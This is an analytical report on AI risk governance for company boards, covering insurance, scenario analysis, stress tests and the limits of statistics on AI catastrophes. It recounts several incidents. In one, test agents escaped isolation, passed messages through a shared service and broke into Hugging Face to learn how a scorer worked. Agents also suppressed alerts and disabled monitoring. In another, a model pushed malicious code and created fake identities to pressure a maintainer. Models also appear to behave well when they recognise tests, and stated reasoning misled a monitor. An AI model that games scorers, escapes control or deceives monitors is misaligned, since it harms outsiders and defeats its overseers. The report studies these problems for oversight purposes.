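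AI also differs from nuclear power in that many policyholders could have losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because an AI model fails. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay between $70 million and $130 million in almost every year. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer would need a century of premiums to cover the $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not thousands of losses at once, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

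CSIS points out that the Price-Anderson Act covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas AI models run inside millions of business processes that no single agency supervises. This is a serious obstacle to insuring the businesses that use AI, but it matters less for the proposal in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which is to insure the handful of developers. Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. The law would require developers to buy catastrophe cover, and they could not meet that requirement with their own captive insurers. Trout accepts that a mutual with so few members could hardly spread a trillion-dollar loss, and expects most of the benefit to come from developers inspecting one another's safety.

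The missing data is a harder problem than he acknowledges. Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that their answers mostly reflected opinion, because insurers collect so little information about how customers use AI. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models. Ed Pocock, writing for a reinsurance broker, asks how insurers can judge a model like Anthropic's Mythos when the people they rely on for evaluations can't use it. Cheap testing helps an insurer only if the developer grants access, and even then a dangerous model may behave well in the test.

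Cyber insurance is a discouraging example of what can happen when insurers lack good information. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University concluded that cyber insurers competed on price, rarely enforced strict security and may have helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Trout replies that these insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and to insist on basic protections. That took them more than 20 years, even with a steady supply of moderate losses to learn from. Insurers of AI catastrophes may not see any moderate losses before a very large one.

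A board can learn from the insurance market even if it never buys a policy. Directors could ask a broker to seek quotes for $50 million, $500 million and $5 billion of cover against harm to third parties, and to record what evidence each insurer requested before it declined. If every insurer wanted the same safeguard records and the company could not produce them, the board would have found a weakness it could fix.

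## Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, managers describe a specific event, assume it has happened and trace its consequences, without first estimating its probability. Directors can therefore work out what they would do in a disaster even if the developer can't insure against it or find a credible estimate of how likely it is.

In a scenario analysis, managers at an AI developer might suppose that the company's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, have broken into another company's systems. They would ask who would notice first, whether that person could stop the agents, who would call the victim and which decisions would go to the board. A forecaster would instead estimate how likely such a break-in is within a year. The managers' answers are useful whether that chance is 1% or 20%, because the company needs a working way to shut the agents down in either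 case.

A stress test estimates the financial effect of a severe event to see whether the company would survive it. If Anthropic switched off all its models for 30 days, it would lose about $5.6 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would survive because it has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. In a reverse stress test, managers start from the company's failure and work back to what could have caused it. A one-month shutdown would not bankrupt Anthropic, so they would have to consider a longer-lasting event, such as a permanent ban on its models while it still owed money on its computing contracts.

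In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle the event talk through their parts in real time. An organiser tells them, for example, that an alert has arrived at two in the morning, and each person says what they would do next. They may discover that the engineer on call can't stop a test without permission from someone who is asleep.

### Do scenarios change decisions?

The best evidence on scenario analysis comes from banking. In early 2009, US regulators made the 19 largest bank groups estimate their losses in a deeper recession than most economists expected, then told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve still runs a yearly test, and the results help determine how much capital each large bank must hold. Its severe scenario for 2025 had unemployment reaching 10% and house prices falling by a third, and the Fed did not say how likely that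 was. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that the tested banks had reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Since 2010, UK regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes that its business has failed and works out what could have caused it.

Climate scenario analysis is a weaker precedent. IFRS S2, an international disclosure standard issued in 2023, requires companies to use climate scenarios to assess whether their strategies would hold up. But a task force that promoted this kind of reporting found that year that fewer than one in five companies described how resilient their strategies were. The Bank of England ran three 30-year climate scenarios with large banks and insurers and estimated in 2022 that climate costs could reduce their annual profits by 10% to 15% on average. It did not use the results to set capital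 requirements, so a bank with a bad result had less reason to change anything.

Much of the evidence on scenario analysis done without a regulator is anecdotal. Shell's planners are famous for preparing its managers for the 1973 oil shock, but the best-known account comes from Pierre Wack, who led the work. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2015 from field experiments on transport experts. Working through scenarios changed the experts' views of particular investments and made them favour more flexible ones.

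People can also run a good exercise and fail to act on it. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

### What AI developers have published

AI developers mostly use scenarios to decide which capabilities to test. In its 2025 framework, Meta described threat scenarios such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and treated a model as critical if it would uniquely enable one of them. The eight routes to disaster in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* are also scenarios, but the company wrote them to explain why each was unlikely, so directors preparing for an emergency have to assume that the explanation was wrong.

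Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, including loss of control and cyberattacks, and base their risk models on those scenarios. Each company decides how many it needs and how detailed to make them. Companies send the full reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary at most, so good scenarios may exist that outsiders can't read. The Code does not require directors to work through the scenarios.

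OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy to run exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model. These were commitments by staff, and no frontier developer appears to have published a scenario that its directors worked through, or a decision they changed because of one. Boards may do this privately, and they have a reason to keep it quiet, because evidence that directors read a scenario and ignored it would help anyone who later sued them.

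### The break-in at Hugging Face

Such a scenario would have had to cover what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a timeline of the attack and the warnings before it. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But they all had access to Artifactory, an internet-connected service that supplied them with software packages.

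OpenAI's staff had three chances to see what was coming:

- **26 May:** Agents in training runs used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for others.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
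- **5 July:** Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 11 July they began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers, using passwords that other people had accidentally exposed and previously unknown flaws. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the company's systems to controlling several clusters of computers. They also downloaded private code.

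Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had targeted its internal systems, and the company connected the two incidents the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool OpenAI's automated scorer. The scorer did not check how they had obtained an answer, but they thought it would. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

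OpenAI emphasizes agents looking for solutions online more. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not stop agents trying to study the scorer. Both accounts point to the impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group.

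Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor were on site for six days. OpenAI set the period they examined, and their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the warnings. The evidence that OpenAI staff missed those warnings therefore comes mainly from the company itself, which had little reason to invent it.

OpenAI also blames gaps in its monitoring. Its systems for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour did not run on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this attack. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and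 disable monitoring.

### What the attack caused, and what merely followed

The attack directly caused some of the costs. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, paused some training of models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It described the cost as significant but gave no amount. It also attributed the tighter safeguards partly to the growing abilities of its Astra model, so the attack did not cause all of the delay.

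California's lawsuit is also a direct result of the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

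The possible bill depends heavily on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and that OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing. With two named defendants, one violation for each of 80 cases would cost very little:

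80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted one violation for each person who had seen a misleading safety statement, a hypothetical 10 million people would bring the total to $50 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change its practices. An order that restricted testing could cost more than the fines.

The attack's link to the federal inquiry is less clear. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that in October the agency demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The attack is very probably among the incidents it is examining.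 But the agency began its inquiry sometime in the summer and has not said what prompted it, and several other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could have contributed.

The delay to OpenAI's stock market listing predates the attack, as the company was already leaning towards 2027 in June. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), citing The New York Times, gave the reasons as Sam Altman's demand for a $1 trillion valuation, unsettled markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares. Shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 13% on the news, a loss the attack could not have caused. On 11 September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Safety worries may have made the decision firmer in September, but they did not make a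 delay unavoidable, since Anthropic listed two months later despite similar worries.

OpenAI had other troubles after July that have not been shown to result from the break-in. At least eight states have sued the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, which is a separate matter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, October 2026) reports a dispute over the dismissal of staff who had been involved in investigating the attack, but their involvement does not establish why they were dismissed. A board that added all these events to the cost of the break-in would overstate what better containment could have saved.

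### A page the board could have read

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee supervised the review after the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It is not publicly known whether any director knew about the warnings in May or June. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A scenario written for the directors in the spring could have read as follows:

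| Part | A model under test breaks into another company |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company tests how well new agents can hack, with some safeguards off. Some agents can't solve their tasks. They find a flaw in a service that all the test computers share and use it to reach the internet. |
| Path | The agents look for ways to cheat. They collect exposed passwords and enter a company that may hold useful information. Staff notice strange traffic, fix one flaw and restart the tests. The agents find another flaw. |
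| Effects on outsiders | The victim loses private data and code, has to rebuild its systems and does not know who is attacking. In a worse version, the victim is a hospital and patients are hurt. |
| Effects on the company | Managers stop the tests and hold back a major training run for at least a month. Regulators demand documents and a state sues. Finance staff estimate each cost and list the ones they can't estimate. |
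| Early warnings | An agent reaches the internet without permission. Agents that should be isolated exchange messages. A shared service fails under their traffic. Staff investigate an alert but leave the test running. |
| Decisions for directors | May tests without safeguards use shared services? Who may restart a test after an escape, and on what evidence? How soon must the company warn a victim? What would make it stop training the model? |

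The page was written with hindsight, and one written in the spring would probably have got some details wrong. But its writer would not have needed to predict any particular software flaw, only to ask what would happen if the isolation failed. OpenAI knew that models cheat on tests, that it was testing their ability to hack, and that the models shared a service with internet access.

Directors would have had to decide in advance, because few boards could meet, understand the problem and give instructions in the 13 hours the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems. If the directors had required a senior review before restarting any test after an escape, the staff on call in June would not have had to decide alone whether to restart. The first warning came 46 days before agents began extracting Hugging Face's secrets. A review in May might still have missed the danger, because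 the agents in that first warning were in training runs, not in the later hacking test.

A rule like this could also stop a lot of useful research. If directors received an urgent call about each of more than 80 incidents, they would soon pay less attention. Staff could instead stop the test themselves, and involve the committee only if agents had entered an outsider's systems or managers wanted to restart after a serious escape. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It also plans clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

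### Weaknesses, and ways to reduce them

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times higher, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Directors who have just read a scenario about stolen passwords and frightened hospital staff could overestimate its likelihood in the same way.

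One remedy is to have specialists estimate the probability of the broad event, such as any unauthorised entry into a third party's systems, before they read the detailed scenario. If they put that at 10% a year and think 30% of such cases would involve exposed passwords, a scenario involving exposed passwords has a probability of 3% a year. Giving directors several different scenarios also helps, because they are then less likely to prepare for just one.

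Managers may also choose scenarios that they already know how to handle, or delay acting on those that would be expensive to prepare for. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, whose defences were designed for about six metres. Managers asked for more study instead of building higher defences, and the tsunami that struck in 2011 was roughly 14 metres high.

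Bank regulators write the scenarios themselves, which reduces the risk that managers will choose only events the bank can easily survive. An AI developer's directors could ask an outside evaluator to write at least one scenario each year, and an employee who opposed a recent release to write another. A reverse stress test also helps, because managers must start with the company's failure and work backward to what could cause it. For each weakness found, the board should name someone to fix it, set a date and provide the money. An internal auditor can check whether the work was done.

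The remaining difficulty is that directors can't rank spending by a scenario alone. A frightening event might deserve less money than a dull one that is 50 times more likely. Where specialists can give even a rough range, directors can compare it with the break-even probability, which is the lowest chance of the event at which a safeguard is worth its cost:

Break-even probability = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ loss it would prevent

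Suppose a break-in would cause $1 billion of harm, and either of two safeguards would prevent it. An off switch for every test costs $5 million a year, so it is worthwhile if the annual chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. A separate set of computers for risky tests costs $200 million a year, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. Directors whose estimates range from 2% to 10% can approve the switch and reject the computers without agreeing on a figure.

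The $1 billion has to include the victims' losses. If the company counted only its own share, say $100 million, the break-even probability would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and some of the same directors would vote against the switch.

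## Why misuse and loss of control resist the usual measures

Directors could choose between the off switch and the separate computers because their estimates of a break-in ranged only from 2% to 10% a year. Estimates of a catastrophe from misuse or loss of control vary much more, and more data of the usual kind may not narrow the range.

A company that estimates the yearly cost of data-centre outages makes four assumptions, usually without noticing. It assumes that next year's failures will resemble last year's, that losses are capped because customers can't withhold more than they pay, and that failures at different sites are roughly independent. It also assumes that the equipment it measures doesn't affect the evidence, as a generator would if it ran better when an engineer was watching.

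| Assumption | Data-centre outage | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future resembles the past | Mostly holds | Fails when attackers adapt or a stronger model arrives | Nobody can check, because no catastrophe has happened |
| Losses have a ceiling | Holds | Holds for most fraud and hacking, but not for a weapon that starts a pandemic | Fails if nobody can undo the harm |
| Events are roughly independent | Mostly holds across sites | Fails when one way round a safeguard works for everyone | Fails when many copies of a model share a flaw |
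| The thing measured does not shape the evidence | Holds | Partly fails, because offenders hide | Fails when a model recognises a test |

### Misuse has incidents but no stable rate

Developers see a lot of misuse. Anthropic (2026) described activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. But it chose the most notable and novel cases, so nobody can calculate a yearly rate from them. Even a complete list would include only the people the company caught. If Anthropic stopped twice as many offenders next year, misuse might have doubled, or its investigators might have improved.

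Unlike a storm, a criminal can study a model's filters and look for ways around them, so a filter's failure rate depends partly on how hard people have tried to beat it so far. Once somebody publishes a trick that works, thousands of others can use it the same day. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

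The models also change faster than the records. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had solved a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, a month after the model's launch. No model had solved it before, so an estimate extrapolated from earlier results would have been zero instead of 30%. Anthropic's misuse cases have a similar lag. Only one of them, a case of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's answers), involved the company's most capable Fable and Mythos models.

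The harm also depends on what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape (2025)* defines the marginal risk of frontier AI as the threats it introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack. Measuring this requires a comparison group. If 40% of novices complete a dangerous task with a model's help and 35% do so with a search engine, the model adds five percentage points. If a rival then releases a free model that also gets 40% of novices through the task, the first model adds nothing, even though it hasn't changed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

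### What a clean record can prove

Loss of control has caused no catastrophe to count. People may take that absence as evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how much evidence it provides.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p in each year, and the years are comparable. The chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

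(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 years without an incident. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and solving the equation exactly for four years without an incident gives an upper bound of 53% a year.

The nuclear industry reached its 15,000 reactor-years because hundreds of reactors were running at once. Pooling five AI developers over four years gives only 20 developer-years and an upper bound of about 14%. Even that bound is too low, because it treats the models of 2022, which could do very little without a person directing them, as comparable with today's. METR drew some confidence from Claude Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against frequent trouble, but they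 can't rule out a rare disaster.

The record is even weaker evidence of the risk of human extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however high the risk was.

Older industries also learned from their accidents. After an air crash, for example, investigators recover the wreckage and manufacturers fix the remaining aircraft. But people might not get a second attempt after a full loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* points out that irreversible or global harm would remove the feedback that let those industries improve gradually.

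### A near miss in July

Without catastrophes to study, people can look at near misses. One of the best documented happened at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

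In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm, but it described the margin in several cases as narrow because avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance.

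Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and the standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. But the formula assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions in the ten runs (one of which used an OpenAI model) also came from a single sustained effort. A report to the board could accurately count 19 near misses by action, ten by run, or essentially one by sustained effort.

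The rate was also measured under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. UK AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. Faulty instructions don't explain every case, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

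The institute's later experiments revealed more than the count did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. They think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. A safety team can act on that finding without knowing how often the behaviour occurs.

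### When a model may know it is being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried in 300 runs. The newer Claude models may be safer, or they may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in only 2% of the runs the researchers examined for this, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

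XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents a disagreement over whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. The institute says it can't tell which. In its study of the four break-ins during its own tests, Anthropic offered some evidence for better training when it found that extra alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

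With no attacks in 300 runs, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on Opus 5.5's attack rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 30 runs would then be evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking, and the bound would rise to 10%. If it recognised every run, there would be no bound. More runs of the same kind would reduce the statistical error, but they wouldn't help with a model that recognises them all.

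Tests can also overstate risk, because a model that thinks its victims are imaginary may behave worse than it would in real life. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tools were returning invented results. Yet in July, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

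Test design also affects the measured rate. In Anthropic's own re-creation of a related incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different scenarios and counted different actions, but a board that asked how often Mythos 5.1 behaves this way could be told 0.3% or 30%.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a model's stated reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic checked whether a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have caught its models' earlier break-ins. It would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed the targets were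 part of the exercise. In September they wrote that they had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

A model that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave would be even harder to catch. UK AISI found no sabotage of research in tests of three earlier Claude models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after an initial 24-hour review. The think tank wants companies to rely less on tests before deployment and more on monitoring models in use.

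### How the worst case takes over the total

These gaps in the evidence would matter less if the answer were not so sensitive to them. If a catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are:

At 1 in 1,000: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

At 1 in 1,000,000: 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000

No available evidence can distinguish between those two probabilities. It would take a clean record of 3,000 years to support the higher figure and one of three million years to support the lower. But the higher figure implies 8 million expected deaths, which would justify stopping almost any project, while the lower implies 8,000, which a government might weigh against the benefits of a new medicine.

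Choosing the lower figure doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a director is 99% sure that the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 but thinks there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000:

0.99 × 8,000 + 0.01 × 8 million ≈ 88,000

A small doubt has made the expected deaths 11 times higher. If a company added up expected deaths across all its risks, this one guess would outweigh everything it had measured carefully. Anyone could then dominate the board's agenda by inventing a terrible enough event. Directors therefore have reason to discuss extinction separately and not add it to the same total as outages and fraud.

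### Five correct answers and a wrong total

Company risk measures also rely on the assumption that each company's figure covers a separate part of the total risk. For misuse, this assumption can be false even if every developer calculates its figure correctly.

Suppose an attacker needs help from one capable model, and five developers each offer one that would suffice. The chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 a year if none of the models is available, and 1 in 1,000 if at least one is. Withdrawing any single model would change nothing, because the other four would remain, so each developer reports a marginal risk of zero. The reported risks therefore add up to zero, even though the five models together make a successful attack ten times more likely.

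Loss of control spreads across companies for other reasons. Developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and buy services from the same firms. All four of Anthropic's break-ins occurred in exercises built by one outside partner. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta then found that their agents had also broken out of test environments. If five developers each face an independent 1% yearly chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. If disaster could come only from a flaw shared by all five, the chance is 1%, but the disaster would be five times as large and no unaffected developer would be left to help. One company's risk register doesn't show which case describes the industry.

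### The argument over marginal risk

Anthropic still has a serious reason for wanting to count marginal risk. It argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that developers face a collective action problem. If one paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. If it does happen, Anthropic could argue, with its board's approval, that its models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

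The company used to take the opposite view. Its first policy, in September 2023, excluded other companies' language models from this kind of comparison in order to avoid a race to the bottom.

Every developer can make the same argument. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from a research group on AI governance, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. If each release adds only 10% to the risk from the models already available, each looks modest. After 24 such releases, the total is about ten times higher:

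1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The paper compares it with a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That rule works because a railway's accident record is known and roughly stable, but in AI each company's latest model becomes part of the next company's baseline. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes the objection more bluntly, saying that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first".

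That is a little unfair, because the policy sets some limits. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. When it relies on the marginal argument, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to seek regulation. If it has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. Williams and Freund see the two kinds of risk assessment as a way for the company to signal that the industry has become too dangerous. The promise to delay may rarely apply, however, because a developer will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

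A fixed baseline would keep small increases from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for novel biological weapons, which is based on what a team could do with the model that it couldn't have done with the best AI of 2023. In the example, comparing the twenty-fourth release with that 2023 baseline shows the whole tenfold increase.

The marginal argument can show whether one company would make the world safer by stopping, but not whether all companies should stop. Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed every relevant developer, which in effect concedes that no board can solve this problem with its own risk assessment.

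### Should anyone put a number on it?

The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that people often use to argue against numbers here. He kept the word "risk" for cases where someone can work out the odds, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. A fire insurer can't say which house will burn but knows roughly how many will. "Uncertainty" was his word for situations too unusual to group with others, such as a manufacturer's decision to build a bigger factory. Applied to AI catastrophes, the argument runs:

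1. A probability has meaning only if it comes from symmetry or from a record of similar cases.
2. A catastrophe from misuse or loss of control has neither.
3. A percentage for such a catastrophe therefore expresses only somebody's opinion.
4. Directors will treat the percentage as a measurement and rely on it too much.
5. Managers should not give directors figures that mislead them.
6. So managers should not give a percentage.

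There is no record to show how often AI causes a catastrophe such as a pandemic, but testers can measure some parts of the risk. For example, they can find out how often a filter blocks requests for help with a known pathogen.

Bayesians reject the opening claim. On their view, which Frank Ramsey set out in 1926 and Leonard Savage developed in 1954, a probability is a degree of belief, and a person's choices reveal it whether or not they write it down. The break-even probability shows how. Suppose a $1 billion delay for more testing would certainly prevent an epidemic that the model might otherwise cause, with 100,000 deaths and $1.3 trillion of harm. Directors who refuse the delay because of its cost have acted as if the chance were below 1 in 1,300:

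$1 billion ÷ $1.3 trillion ≈ 0.08%

They can decline to state a probability, but they still have to decide about the delay. If 0.08% seems too confident to state, they have good reason to reconsider.

People's choices don't always reveal a definite belief about probability. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn explains both preferences. Bayesian updating also does little when evidence is scarce. Suppose one director starts with a yearly risk of 1 in 100, held as firmly as if she had seen one disaster in 100 years, and another starts with 1 in 10,000, held as firmly as if he had seen one in 10,000 years. After four years without a disaster, the usual formula lowers her estimate to 1 in 104 and his to 1 in 10,004. Both have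 reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates still differ by a factor of almost 100.

False precision is the more practical worry. People may mistake a figure such as 0.37% for a measurement and multiply it by other figures. Once a board sets a limit, managers can also adjust doubtful assumptions until the estimate falls just below it, and nobody can prove them wrong. But vague words mislead readers too, as Sherman Kent's colleagues showed, and a range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100" at least shows how uncertain the estimate is.

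The argument therefore implies only that managers shouldn't give directors a single unexplained percentage for a catastrophe, or add such a figure to measured losses. They can still give a wide range with reasons, or say how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. Knight's work gives little support for withholding estimates, because he observed that business people under uncertainty form the best estimate they can and also judge how far to trust it.

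### What a company can count instead

Near misses are the most obvious substitute for data on catastrophes. Airlines have collected reports of them for decades, and a rise in one type of error can prompt a fix before anyone dies. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurer, claimed that factories had about 300 harmless accidents for every serious injury. Later researchers disputed his ratio even for factories. AI has had no catastrophes from which to calculate a ratio, so a developer can't convert a count of near misses into a probability of disaster.

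The number of recorded incidents also depends on who looks for them. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the company's earliest then-known break-in had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gone unnoticed even longer. By late September, Reuters had counted more than 15 disclosed incidents at OpenAI over two months, far fewer than the 80 or more that the company reported to California. A rising count may reflect better detection, and a board that rewarded managers for low counts would soon get low counts whether or not incidents had become rarer.

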